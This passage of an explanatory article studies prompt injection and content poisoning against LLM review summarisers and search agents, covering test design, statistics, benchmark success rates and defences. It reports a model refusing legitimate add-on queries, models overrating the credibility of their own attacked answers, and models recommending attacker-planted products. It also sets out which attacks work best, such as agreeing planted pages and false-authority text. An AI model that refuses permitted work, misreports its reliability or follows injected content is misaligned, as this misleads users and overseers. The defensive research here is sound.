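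Wu and Saxena say an outsider mounts an attack by secretly shifting the balance of the retrieved passages in any direction. Under this definition, nobody has to decide what a neutral answer would be, but whether something is an attack depends mostly on secrecy. A charity that openly publishes ten articles in favour of a policy could affect the answers just as much as an attacker who publishes them under ten false names.

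Another possible test is whether the edit would influence a person in the same way. Clearer writing helps human readers as well as models, so an author who gains from it has persuaded both. If people judge two versions to be equally good but the model rates one higher, the author has gained from a flaw in the model. Kaneko similarly argues that a reviewer whose scores depend on superficial phrasing is not judging the substance of a paper. One objection is that this test makes an author's guilt depend on flaws in the model that the author may not know about.

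For content poisoning, the most useful of these tests seems to be comparing the summary with what human readers would conclude from the sources, because the harm lies in the difference between the two. Intent still matters when a shop decides whether to punish someone. But the shop can look for this difference without knowing who wrote a review or why, by giving its analyser two wordings of the same facts and comparing the summaries.

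## Measuring whether a summary was steered

A shop that compares summaries of two wordings has to work out which differences the wording caused. Most applications pick each token partly at random, so the same 100 reviews can produce a favorable summary on one run and a less favorable one on the next. To blame an edit for a bad summary, the shop first has to know how often bad summaries appear without that edit.

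### A paired test

In a paired test, the analyser summarises a clean and an altered version of the same source, so that the two summaries of each product can be compared. If a rival wants to turn positive summaries negative, for example, a tester can use paired tests to measure how often a certain kind of edit does this.

1. The tester fixes the model version, the prompt, the number of runs and the rule for a "negative" summary before seeing any results.
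2. The analyser summarises each clean source five times. If most of the five summaries are negative, the product drops out, because the rival has nothing to gain there.
3. The analyser summarises each remaining clean source once more, as a control.
4. It summarises the altered source once, with the same settings and the same order of reviews.
5. The tester shuffles the summaries from steps 3 and 4 and removes their labels. Someone who does not know which are which scores them.
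6. Other people, who have not seen the summaries, judge whether they can notice the edit.

The control has to be a new run. The tester kept only products that did well in the first five runs, so reusing those runs as the control would make the analyser look steadier than it is.

The control also needs as many attempts as the attacker. If an attacker tries 25 wordings and keeps the one with the worst summary, the fair comparison is the worst of 25 clean summaries. A tester can add a third version of each source, reworded with no particular aim, as Kaneko did with ordinary paraphrases of abstracts. This separates the effect of a chosen wording from the effect of any rewording.

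### An invented example with 100 products

Of 100 products, 92 have a clean summary that is not negative. After the edit, 34 of those 92 summaries (37%) turn negative.

With other products the figure would have been somewhat different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, calculated by a method that captures it in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a version that also works for small samples and for rates near zero. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of products and z = 1.96, it is

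[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

Here the interval is (0.370 + 0.021 ± 0.101) / 1.042, or about 28% to 47%. It accounts only for random variation in which products the tester picked, so it doesn't apply to other edits or models.

In the control run, 5 of the 92 summaries turn negative by chance. The edit therefore accounts for about 29 extra negative summaries, or 32%.

The tester can also use McNemar's test to check whether chance alone could explain the gap. Suppose 3 products turned negative in both runs, 31 only after the edit and 2 only in the control. The test leaves out the 3 because they turned negative with or without the edit. If the edit had no effect, each of the other 33 would be equally likely to turn negative in either run, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 2 would occur less than once in seven million tests.

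Counting every negative summary after the attack can overstate the edit's effect. If the eight products that started out with negative summaries still have them, the count is 42 out of 100, and the edit gets credit for eight summaries it did not change. The error grows with the share of summaries that were already negative. If 60 of 100 were negative before the attack, an edit that does nothing would have a "success rate" of 60%.

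Repeated attempts can mislead just as badly. If every product had a 5.4% chance of a negative summary on each clean run, about 75% of them would get at least one in 25 runs. In practice, a few borderline products probably cause most of the chance results, which would make the true figure lower. But an attacker who reports only the best of 25 attempts for each product could still claim a high success rate for an edit that has no effect.

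### Scoring the summaries

The example assumes that someone can tell whether a summary is negative, but every common method gets some cases wrong. A false positive is a faithful summary that the method counts as steered, and a false negative is a steered summary that it misses.

| Method | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the word "useless" | "The manual is useless, but buyers love the sound" | "Save your money" |
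| Change in sentiment or star rating | The rating slips from 4.5 to 4 because this run mentions the price | Warm praise, followed by advice to buy another brand |
| Text similarity | Two faithful summaries that share few words | "Buyers recommend them" becomes "Buyers don't recommend them" |
| LLM judge | The judge takes one reported complaint for a negative verdict | The judge accepts "some buyers report hinge trouble" because one buyer did |
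| Human raters | A rater who dislikes the brand reads a mixed summary as negative | A tired rater overlooks a warning in the last sentence |

A keyword search works for a fixed target sentence, as in Wang and colleagues' ObliInjection tests, but not for the softened summaries common in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

Similarity scores can fail to distinguish texts about the same subject from texts about different ones. BERTScore matches the tokens of two texts by their embeddings, so different words with related meanings count as partly alike. *Breaking the Reviewer* calculated it for pairs of human-written reviews of scientific papers. Two reviews of the same paper scored 0.840 on average, and two reviews of different papers scored 0.847. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, did distinguish them, with scores of 0.41 for the same paper and 0.22 for different papers. A BERTScore of 0.85 between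 summaries generated before and after an attack therefore reveals very little, unless clean summaries of the same product score much higher against each other.

LLM judges can apply a detailed rule to thousands of summaries, but the results depend on both the rule and the choice of judge. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that search the web and recommend products or services. The judge counted a recommendation of the attacker's product as a success even if the answer also advised the user to consult a professional. In 572 runs without an attack, the judge reported one success, on a question about vitamin D, and the researchers overruled it after reading the answer.

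The models also rated the credibility of their own answers to questions about consumer technology, on a scale from 0 to 1. When an attack succeeded, the models rated their answers 0.61 on average, while a separate judge rated the same answers 0.30. When an attack failed, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. A shop should therefore not rely on a model to check its own summaries.

The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was also one of the models under test. To check whether it favoured its own answers, Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 re-judge a sample of them, and the two judges agreed every time. But attacks on GPT-5.4-mini had succeeded only twice in the main test, so the sample can have included very few successful attacks for the judges to disagree about.

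Human raters are the usual standard for checking a judge, but they may disagree with each other. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists rated 105 summaries of scan reports. Their agreement was measured with the macro F1 score, which is 1 when two raters always agree and gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones. It was 0.54 on whether a summary kept the facts, 0.50 on whether it kept the degree of certainty and 0.46 on whether it added anything.

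On these yes-or-no questions, two people who answered at random, choosing yes and no equally often, would score about 0.5. The radiologists' agreement was therefore close to chance. An LLM judge, GPT-5, agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but this does little to show that its judgments are reliable. The radiologists agreed more on whether the summary reflected a particular change in the report, scoring 0.61 on a three-point scale where random answers would score about 0.33. Looking for a known change is probably easier than judging a summary as a whole.

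A tester who uses a scale also has to compare each score with the clean summary's score, because a clean summary can score above zero. Chen and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a reference answer towards the attacker's claim. Clean answers averaged 0.11, and 38 of the 572 scored 0.5 or more, mostly because the reference answers on health were more cautious than current medical guidelines. The researchers therefore subtracted each model's clean score from its score under attack on the same question.

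### Measuring whether people notice the edit

Testing the summaries does not show whether the edit was imperceptible. Many papers use automatic scores to judge this, but each score measures something slightly different from what a reader would notice.

Edit distance counts the characters or words that an attacker inserted, deleted or replaced. It is exact and easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how much an edit matters to readers. Adding "not" changes only a few characters and can reverse a sentence's meaning, while moving a whole paragraph changes many and may not bother anyone. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, ranking the five kinds of edit by the share of characters changed almost reverses their ranking by how often people noticed them. Stray punctuation changed the least, only 0.7% of the characters in the edited sentences, yet students picked out those papers most often. Substitutes proposed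 by a language model changed 13.6%, and students were worst at picking out those papers.

Perplexity, which Kaneko used to rule out unnatural abstracts, can expose a run of random tokens. However, a filter that flags high perplexity can miss a fluent lie about a warranty and flag an honest review full of slang and spelling mistakes. When Wang and colleagues adapted altered texts to one perplexity filter, it missed 92.6% of them and flagged 3.6% of the clean texts. Passing the filter did not make the altered texts look normal to a person.

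BERTScore is meant to check that an edit preserved the meaning, which is only part of being imperceptible. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, all four kinds of typo, punctuation and word edits scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Sentences in biblical style scored 0.86, which may not show that the meaning survived, because reviews of two different papers scored 0.85. The comparison is rough, since the first figure compares sentences and the second compares whole reviews.

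For hidden text, a tester can display the original and edited versions and compare the images pixel by pixel. If the images are identical, no sighted reader can notice the edit on that screen. The edit may still show in another browser or when someone copies the text into an email. The test also doesn't cover blind readers, who might hear an instruction hidden in a screen-reader label. Verma and Yadav used such labels, among other places.

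The most direct measure is to ask people, though their answers depend on what they have been told. Researchers can warn readers that someone may have altered the text, or give them an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to buy the headphones, and ask only afterwards whether anything seemed odd. Readers will usually catch more when warned. A moderator looking for attacks is much like the warned readers, such as the students in *Breaking the Reviewer*, while a shopper is closer to the unwarned ones.

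Either test should include clean texts. If 30% of readers find the altered review odd and 28% find the clean one odd, readers have hardly noticed the edit. When readers see both versions and pick the one they think was altered, guessing would be right 50% of the time.

A small test cannot establish that an edit is unnoticeable. If four of eight people choose correctly, the result matches guessing, but the 95% interval for the true rate of correct choices runs from 22% to 78%, so people might well be able to spot the edit most of the time.

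### Steered summaries and changed sources

The paired test assumes that both versions of the source contain the same facts. If someone changes "a slight creak in the hinge" to "a severe creak in the hinge", the summary should become more negative, and a tester would be wrong to count that as steering because the analyser has summarised the text correctly. If the creak is actually slight, the error is in the edited review.

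| | Summary keeps its message | Summary changes its message |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts in the source | Correct | Steered |
| Different facts in the source | Missed the change | Correct, if it matches the new facts |

An analyser needs to pass both kinds of test, because one that wrote "buyers have mixed opinions" about every product could never be steered but would be useless.

Paschali and colleagues tested the case in the bottom row of the table. Patients in the United States can now read their own radiology reports, and hospitals may want LLMs to put these into plain language. The researchers built a dictionary of 247 medical terms, each with replacements that change the meaning, such as "severe" for "mild". A radiologist checked the dictionary. They altered the conclusions of 300 reports on CT and MRI scans, replacing one term, up to four terms or up to 16 terms in each. In a separate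 test, they deleted whole findings. Six models summarised the original and altered versions, using two prompts.

In the example used to explain the method, a medical report describes "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall with "no evidence" of inflammation. The altered report replaces these phrases with "severe" and "cannot exclude". The patient then reads in the new summary that the thickening is severe and that inflammation cannot be ruled out. This would alarm the patient, even though the model summarized the altered report accurately.

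In another case, the researchers changed the swelling of some lymph nodes from "mild" to "marked". Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary for the patient mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung", which is true of both versions of the report but leaves out the increase in severity.

GPT-5, as judge, listed the differences between the summaries of the original and the altered report. If a replaced term was not on the list, the researchers counted a miss. GPT-5-mini had the best scores for keeping facts and certainty, but it often missed the words that qualify a finding:

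| Type of term | Missed by GPT-5-mini | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Descriptions, such as "mild" or "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Diseases | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The worst single word was "suspicious", for which GPT-5-mini missed 24 of 46 changes (52%, with a Wilson interval of about 38% to 66%). For descriptions as a group, 331 misses in 1,558 changes give a much narrower interval of 19% to 23%. This interval is still somewhat too narrow, because many of the changes come from the same reports and are not independent.

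The models followed deletions better than replacements. GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected 87% to 90% of deletions, compared with 39% to 40% of the cases with replaced terms. They partly reflected the change in another 42% to 43% of the replacement cases, which is natural when a report has several altered words.

A miss is not always an error, because replacing "mild" could make no difference if the summary of the original report had already left the word out. The count also depends on the judge's wording. A program searched the judge's list for the replaced terms, so it could have recorded a false miss if the judge described a change in other words. The researchers generated each summary only once, so they cannot say how many of the differences would have appeared between two summaries of the same report.

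The misses still matter for review analysers. If models often drop words such as "substantial" without any attack, the summary of an unaltered review may already play down a cracked hinge. A tester who finds "some hinge trouble" in the summary of an altered review therefore has to check how often summaries of the original contain the same phrase.

### Planted pages

Chen and colleagues measured something else again, namely how often a search agent endorses a product because of pages an attacker has published. Their benchmark, SearchGEO, has 44 tasks, 11 each from health, finance, law and consumer technology. A user might ask about supplements for diabetes, and the attacker wants the agent to recommend an invented brand. Each of 13 models did every task once with clean search results and once under each of six attack conditions:

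- an instruction hidden in the code of a page
- false evidence, stated as fact, in the same hiding places
- a search snippet that makes the claim, although the page itself does not
- a page that poses as an expert or institutional source
- three pages of different kinds that agree without citing one another
- three pages that agree and cite one another

The agents received up to ten results per search. The attacker's page replaced the top result in the first four conditions, and the attacker's three pages replaced the top three in the others. An attack counted as successful if the judge found that the agent had recommended the brand. The brands did not exist, so a model was very unlikely to recommend one by chance, and none did in the clean runs. This makes a recommendation better evidence of steering than a negative verdict, which any model may reach unaided.

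| Model | All six conditions | Posing as an authority | Three pages that agree | Three pages that cite one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
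| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Hidden text and misleading snippets rarely worked. On average, hidden instructions succeeded in 0.3% of cases, hidden false evidence in 2.4% and misleading snippets in 1.2%. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, endorsing the brand in 2.3% of cases when the hidden text was an instruction but in 18.2% when it was false evidence. This gives some support to the worry that a model trained to ignore hidden instructions may still treat hidden claims as evidence.

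Some failed attacks also shifted the answer towards the attacker's claim. When the three pages cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that did not endorse the brand shifted by at least 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Chen and colleagues ran each clean task only once per model, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. For hidden instructions, which almost never succeeded, only 2.5% of such answers shifted that far. If chance alone produces shifts at about that rate, most of the 15.0% is a real effect.

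A model can also have a low attack success rate because it rejects legitimate content too. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues used ten scenarios that asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. With clean search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer in any scenario, and in eight it rejected OpenClaw or the idea of using an add-on for it. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten sensibly. When the researchers planted three pages about an invented add-on, Claude rejected it every time, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it every time and supplied the install command. In the main test, GPT-5.4-mini had endorsed the attacker's brand in only 0.8% of cases.

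SearchGEO measures how well a model judges its sources, because the planted pages add evidence. When three sources praise a supplement, a summary that reports the praise may be faithful to them, and the agent's mistake is to trust them. A small edit, by contrast, leaves the facts unchanged, so any change in the verdict is an error.

The attacker also starts from a different position. The researchers assumed that the planted pages had already reached the top of the search results and displaced genuine ones, whereas a headphone buyer who rewords one of 100 reviews displaces none. Most of the planted pages are openly visible, so a human reader has to judge whether they look credible rather than notice a change.

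### Why success rates cannot be ranked

The published figures for ObliInjection (99.0%) and for three planted pages against Gemini 3 Flash (72.7%) cannot be compared to judge which attack is stronger, because the attacks had different goals and used different kinds of text. ObliInjection's figure is for replacing a summary with a crude sentence, using text that a program had tuned to the model. The 72.7% is for getting a product recommended in an ordinary answer, with pages that had not been tuned to any model.

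One set of results can produce several rates. The invented test of 100 products gives 42% if the tester counts every negative summary, 37% after removing the products whose summaries were negative to begin with, and 32% after subtracting chance. A paper that reports only its final percentage may have used any of these methods.

The success rate also depends on how many sources the attacker controls. Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of agreeing pages, and the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same page made almost no difference. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many sources were altered and how many were unaltered.

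A model's overall ranking depends on which attacks are tested. Gemini 3 Flash has the worst overall rate in the benchmark, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse against pages that cite one another.

Studies also differ in their thresholds for success, the number of attempts they allow and the age of the models they test. *Breaking the Reviewer* counted a rise of one point out of 80 as a success after dozens of queries, whereas Chen and colleagues required a clear recommendation from a single run. To find out which of two edits is stronger, a tester has to apply each to the same sources, generate the summaries with the same version of the same model, and have the same blind raters score them.

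## Defences and how well they hold

A shop can try to stop an altered review at several points between parsing the file and displaying the summary. Early defences remove text that a program can detect as abnormal. Later ones limit how much a single review can change the summary, or help shoppers check it. Most defences work against only one kind of edit.

### Reading only what the page displays

An application can keep hidden text from the model by taking an image of each page and extracting the words with optical character recognition (OCR). This removes comments, white text on white and invisible characters in one step. The method needs extra computing, and OCR makes mistakes, especially in tables and small print. It also drops text that authors hide for good reasons, such as image descriptions for blind readers.

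An application can instead keep the parser's text and use OCR as a check. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT*, proposed this for conferences where reviewers use LLMs. Their program divides a PDF into blocks and extracts the text of each block twice. For block i it computes

Δᵢ = d(parser textᵢ, OCR textᵢ)

where d measures how far the two texts differ. A large difference suggests hidden words. The program also looks for phrases that read like instructions or demand a rating, and it rejects a document that exceeds a set limit on either check.

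The tool, which compares parsed text with OCR, classified ten clean and ten altered papers without an error. With samples this small, the 95% Wilson interval for each error rate runs from 0 to 28%. PhantomLint, an earlier tool that makes the same kind of comparison, provides better evidence for the idea. According to Gharami and colleagues, its developer ran it on more than 3,000 documents and got very few false alarms.

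Neither version of the defence affects visible text. A reworded review reads the same to the parser and to OCR.

### Normalising characters

A shop that receives plain review text only has to clean up special characters. The standard Unicode procedure merges different encodings of the same letter, such as an "é" stored as one character or as two. It does not merge the Latin and Cyrillic "a", because they are different letters. To catch swaps like that, the shop needs a table of look-alike letters. It should apply the table only to words that mix alphabets, or it will damage reviews in Russian.

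The shop has to keep some invisible characters, including joiners, which shape words in Persian and several Indian scripts and hold some emoji together. It can keep joiners where they have a function and delete them elsewhere. This filtering takes almost no computing, but it has no effect on attacks written in ordinary letters.

### Filters and detectors

A perplexity filter looks for improbable text. For a text of N tokens, perplexity is

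PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, as in a random string, it is 10,000. The filter discards anything above a chosen threshold.

The filter that Wang and colleagues evaded also flagged 3.6% of clean texts. At that rate, a shop would lose three or four of the 99 honest headphone reviews, and a disproportionate share of those would probably come from buyers who write in a second language. The filter is even less useful against rewording, because the search in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* discarded any abstract whose perplexity exceeded the original's by more than 20%. A threshold low enough to catch the remaining reworded abstracts would also catch many honest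 ones.

Other detectors look for instructions. Known-answer detection puts a small task with a known answer in front of the suspect text and gives both to a model. If the model does not return the answer, something in the text has probably interfered with the task. DataSentinel does the same with a model trained for the purpose. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DataSentinel flagged 0.2% of the clean texts but missed 79.6% of the altered ones.

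On long documents, honest texts also cause trouble. Liu and colleagues ran nine detectors on synthetic documents of thousands of tokens, half of them with an injected false claim of authority. Four of the detectors were useless, because they flagged either every document or none. The other five did as follows:

| Detector | Honest papers flagged | Altered papers missed | Honest email threads flagged | Altered email threads missed |
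|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 3% | 43% | 21% |
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% | 77% | 14% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% | 0% | 85% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 62% | 1% | 98% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 0% | 95% | 0% |

Splitting the documents into small pieces did not solve the problem. The detectors missed less but raised more false alarms, since each piece is another chance to be wrong. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest pieces, independently of one another, it will flag 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰) of honest papers that have 20 pieces.

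A review analyser is better placed than a conference to use a detector. It can test each short review separately, and a false alarm removes only one review out of 100, whereas a conference might reject an honest author's paper. At DataSentinel's false-alarm rate of 0.2%, about one product in five would lose an honest review.

Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026) report in *SafeReview* that Prompt Guard 2 led to the rejection of 88.1% of acceptable papers, but this figure is doubtful. It rose to 93.8% when they raised the threshold. A higher threshold makes the detector flag fewer papers, so the rate of false alarms should have fallen. The figure may instead be the share of altered papers that the detector missed.

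### Rewording the source first

Paraphrasing every source with a model before summarising it may break an attack that depends on exact wording, whether a string of odd tokens or a phrase picked for its effect.

*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* tested paraphrasing as a defence against its own attack. Paraphrasing the altered abstract again lowered the inflated score, but not to its original level. In practice, a conference would not know which passage to paraphrase, so the paper also tested paraphrasing one to ten randomly chosen paragraphs outside the abstract. This lowered the score less, though the effect grew with the number of paragraphs. The altered abstract was still there, so the effect of its wording apparently depends partly on the text around it.

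Paraphrasing needs an extra model call for each source, and the paraphrasing model can itself follow an injected instruction. Paraphrasing can also lose evidence. For example, it may turn a buyer's report that the hinge "snapped clean through" into "problems with the hinge", which softens the complaint as the headphone seller wanted.

### One vote per review

The defences so far try to recognise or destroy an attack. Another approach is to accept that some altered reviews will get through and limit the damage each can do. Suppose the analyser reads each headphone review on its own and gives it a vote v, from 0 for "don't buy" to 1 for "buy". An ordinary program, not a language model, then takes the average:

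V = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀) / 100

An altered review can change its vote by at most 1, so it can move V by at most 0.01. If an attacker alters k of n reviews, V moves by at most k/n.

With sixty votes of 0 and forty of 1, V is 0.40. A single altered review can raise V to at most 0.41, which is too low if the shop prints "recommended" only above 0.50. The limit is the same whether the review contains a command, an attack sequence or a clever rewording, because it comes from the arithmetic and not from the model's judgement. A seller who posts new reviews from fake accounts would need 21 reviews to raise V above 0.50.

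The limit holds only if the first step passes on nothing but the number and the average includes all the reviews. If the analyser passes a short written summary of each review to a second model, that model can follow a command that the first model copied into the summary. If the analyser averages only 20 selected reviews, one altered review can move the result by 0.05.

To produce a summary rather than an average, the analyser could fill in a form for each review, recording for instance whether the hinge broke, held or was not mentioned. A program would then count the answers and put them into a fixed sentence, such as "60 of 100 buyers report a cracked hinge". This is safe, but it loses anything the form has no field for, such as the dispute over whether rough handling caused the cracks. It also gives every review the same weight, so one buyer's report of a battery fire counts for only 1%,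 even though a shopper would want to know about it. The method also takes more computing, because the analyser has to process its instructions again for every review. Instructions of 200 tokens would add about 20,000 tokens to the 5,000 in the reviews.

A compromise is to divide the reviews into ten groups of ten, get a verdict on each group and combine the verdicts by vote. The model can then compare reviews within a group, and one altered review can affect at most one of the ten verdicts.

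Wang and colleagues showed why the groups must not overlap. They had the analyser produce 50 summaries, each from all the reviews except one chosen at random, and took the majority response. Their attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time, because the altered review was missing from only about one run in 100 and so corrupted nearly every vote. Polling several models about the same document has the same weakness. Xin and colleagues tested a system that simulates four reviewers per paper, and across 140 attacked papers the four usually gave the same inflated score.

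### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also train the model itself. Changing the prompt is the easiest alternative, but it does very little. In Liu and colleagues' tests on long synthetic documents, the attack still worked at least 90% of the time when the prompt included a warning, marked where the document began and ended, or repeated the task after the document. On real CVs, the attack worked about 40% of the time with or without these changes.

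MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of a small Llama model that its developers trained to prefer responses to the user's task over responses to injected ones. On three earlier benchmarks, where texts have tens to hundreds of tokens, attacks on it succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. On the long synthetic documents they succeeded as follows:

| Task | Undefended model | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing papers | 100% | 100% |
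| Screening CVs | 100% | 100% |
| Summarising emails | 97% | 40% |
| Reviewing code | 94% | 71% |

The benefit for emails may be smaller than the table suggests, because elsewhere Liu and colleagues report 70% for the same undefended model and attack. On real CVs, the trained model did worse than the original model, at 100% against 42%. The trained model also gave a top score to 15% of the synthetic papers that contained no attack, compared with 3% for the original.

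Length itself seems to cause much of the failure. The same attack on MetaSecAlign 8B never worked when the model was given only a paper's abstract. It worked 2% of the time when two more sections were added, and 78% of the time with the whole paper. The 78% is probably an average over all four tasks, since the main test gives 100% for papers. Liu and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text may dilute whatever the model learned to react to, or that the position of the injected text matters, but they did not test either explanation. They also caution that the 70B version may do better.

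The training has held up on short inputs, so it is more likely to protect a model that reads the headphone reviews one at a time than one that reads all 100 together.

A defence has also only been shown to work against the kinds of attack it was tested on. On email summaries, five older attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, with no added defence, in 0% to 3% of cases, but text that falsely claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded in 69%. The older attacks used a sentence or two, while the published example of the false-authority attack is a long paragraph that also gives reasons to comply. This extra persuasion may explain part of the difference. In a broader test, summarised by Gharami and colleagues, Nasr and other researchers designed attacks specifically for each of 12 published defences. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although several of the original papers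 had reported failure rates near zero.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Xin and colleagues tried to deal with new attacks by training an attacker and a reviewer in turn. The attacker, a small language model, writes 8 to 12 sentences to insert into a paper. Its reward is the rise in score:

reward = score with the inserted text − score without it

The reviewing model then trains on pairs of reviews. Both belong to the altered paper, but the preferred one, y⁺, is what the reviewer wrote about the clean version, and the rejected one, y⁻, is what it wrote under attack. The training minimises

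loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to a review, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this round, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the clean review and less likely to write the inflated one. The next round starts with a new attacker trained against the improved reviewer. The three rounds used 500 papers.

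The researchers tested the result, SafeReview, on 1,286 other papers with human decisions. The table gives the share of rejected papers that the LLM reviewer wrongly accepted:

| Attacking model | No defence | One round of training | SafeReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | not reported | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.4% | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6% | 40.6% | 37.0% |

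SafeReview reduces the damage but leaves much of it. The first attacker raised wrongful acceptances by 18 percentage points without a defence and by almost 9 with SafeReview. For the other two attackers, about 60% of the increase remained. Against both Qwen attackers, a single round of training produced most of the improvement, and the contest between attacker and defender added only one or two points.

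SafeReview's side effects on honest papers were mostly favourable. It wrongly rejected 36.7% of acceptable papers, down from 45.9%, and its ranking of papers agreed slightly better with the human one (a correlation of 0.39, up from 0.37). However, its scores varied more when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly. The underlying reviewer is also weak, getting about a third of its decisions wrong even without an attack.

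### Injection rates for newer models

Some of these tests include commercial models from 2026. Averaged over Liu and colleagues' four tasks, the false claim of authority led GPT-5.6 to give the attacker's preferred answer 61% of the time, compared with 8% without any attack. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the rates were 98% and 10%.

Xin and colleagues reused the sentences their trained attacker had inserted, unchanged, on models it had not been trained against. On 300 papers, the share of rejected papers that Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrongly accepted rose from 19.9% to 84.1%, and the share for GPT-5.4 rose from 32.7% to 51.6%.

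These rates seem to contradict Chen and colleagues, who found that instructions in the code of web pages succeeded only 0.3% of the time, on average, against 13 recent models. Differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap. Chen and colleagues put an instruction on one page among up to ten search results and tried to make the agent recommend an unknown brand. In the other two studies, the model had only the attacker's document to judge, and the inserted text argued for a judgement the model was about to make anyway. The headphone analyser falls between these cases because it reads many sources, like the search agents, but has to reach a verdict. A shop therefore can't judge how exposed it is from a single "injection rate" for a model.

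### Edits with no instruction to ignore

A reworded review contains no command, so detecting commands or training a model to ignore them doesn't protect against it. The model instead has to respond to what the review reports without being influenced by how the buyer phrased it. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only inserted instructions, not subtler changes of wording.

Developers could train for this skill directly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, worked with models that give texts a score, including those that choose which passages a search application passes on. In one of their methods, a model reads a text x and a paraphrase x′, and training penalises the squared difference between the scores:

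penalty = (s(x) − s(x′))²

This training is close to what a review analyser needs when it selects sentences. It made the models only slightly harder to attack, and the researchers left it out of their final combination of methods. But their attacks swapped words and characters or inserted unrelated text, so the result doesn't show how well the training would work against a careful paraphrase. They also found that training against one kind of edit often gave little protection against others, and that combining several worked better. A shop therefore can't assume that a model hardened against injected commands is any less sensitive to wording.

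The one-vote method limits the effect of rewording. The model can still misread a reworded review as satisfied, but that mistake changes only one vote.

### Testing whether the summary is stable

After the model has written a summary, the application can change the input slightly and see whether the output changes too. Gharami and colleagues include such a check in their design. It paraphrases or shuffles the input k times and computes

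Γ = (1/k) Σ d(y, yⱼ)

where y is the original output, yⱼ is the output for the j-th changed input, and d is how far they differ. A high Γ counts as a sign of attack, on the theory that attacks are fragile. JailGuard, an earlier detector based on the same theory, reached an accuracy of up to 86% on text, according to their summary. They report no separate result for their own stability check, so their perfect score on 20 papers says nothing about it.

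The theory does not fit every attack. Wang and colleagues designed ObliInjection to work in any order, so shuffling the reviews would mostly produce the same sentence. In the 140 attacked papers mentioned earlier, the typical spread (standard deviation) of the four simulated reviewers' scores fell from 0.88 to 0.09. The four reviewers read the same text rather than altered versions of it, but their scores suggest that unusually close agreement can be as much of a warning as disagreement.

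The check may be more useful against rewording. Paraphrasing removes some of a tuned abstract's advantage, so its score should drop noticeably. The scores of honest abstracts also shift a little, and the shop or conference would first have to measure by how much. Each check also multiplies the computation needed for a summary by the number of variants.

### Showing the reviews behind each claim

The last defence is to link each claim in the summary to the reviews that support it, and it relies on the shopper to check them. A false warranty period is then easier to spot, because the linked review either does not mention a warranty or gives a different figure. A program can easily check that a quotation occurs in the linked review. Checking whether a paraphrase is fair is harder, and if the shop uses another model to do it, an attacker can try to influence that model too.

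Links to sources also help against text that attackers expect nobody to read. Readers are unlikely to notice a command at the end of one review among 99 others, but they are more likely to see it when that review is the only source for a claim in the summary.

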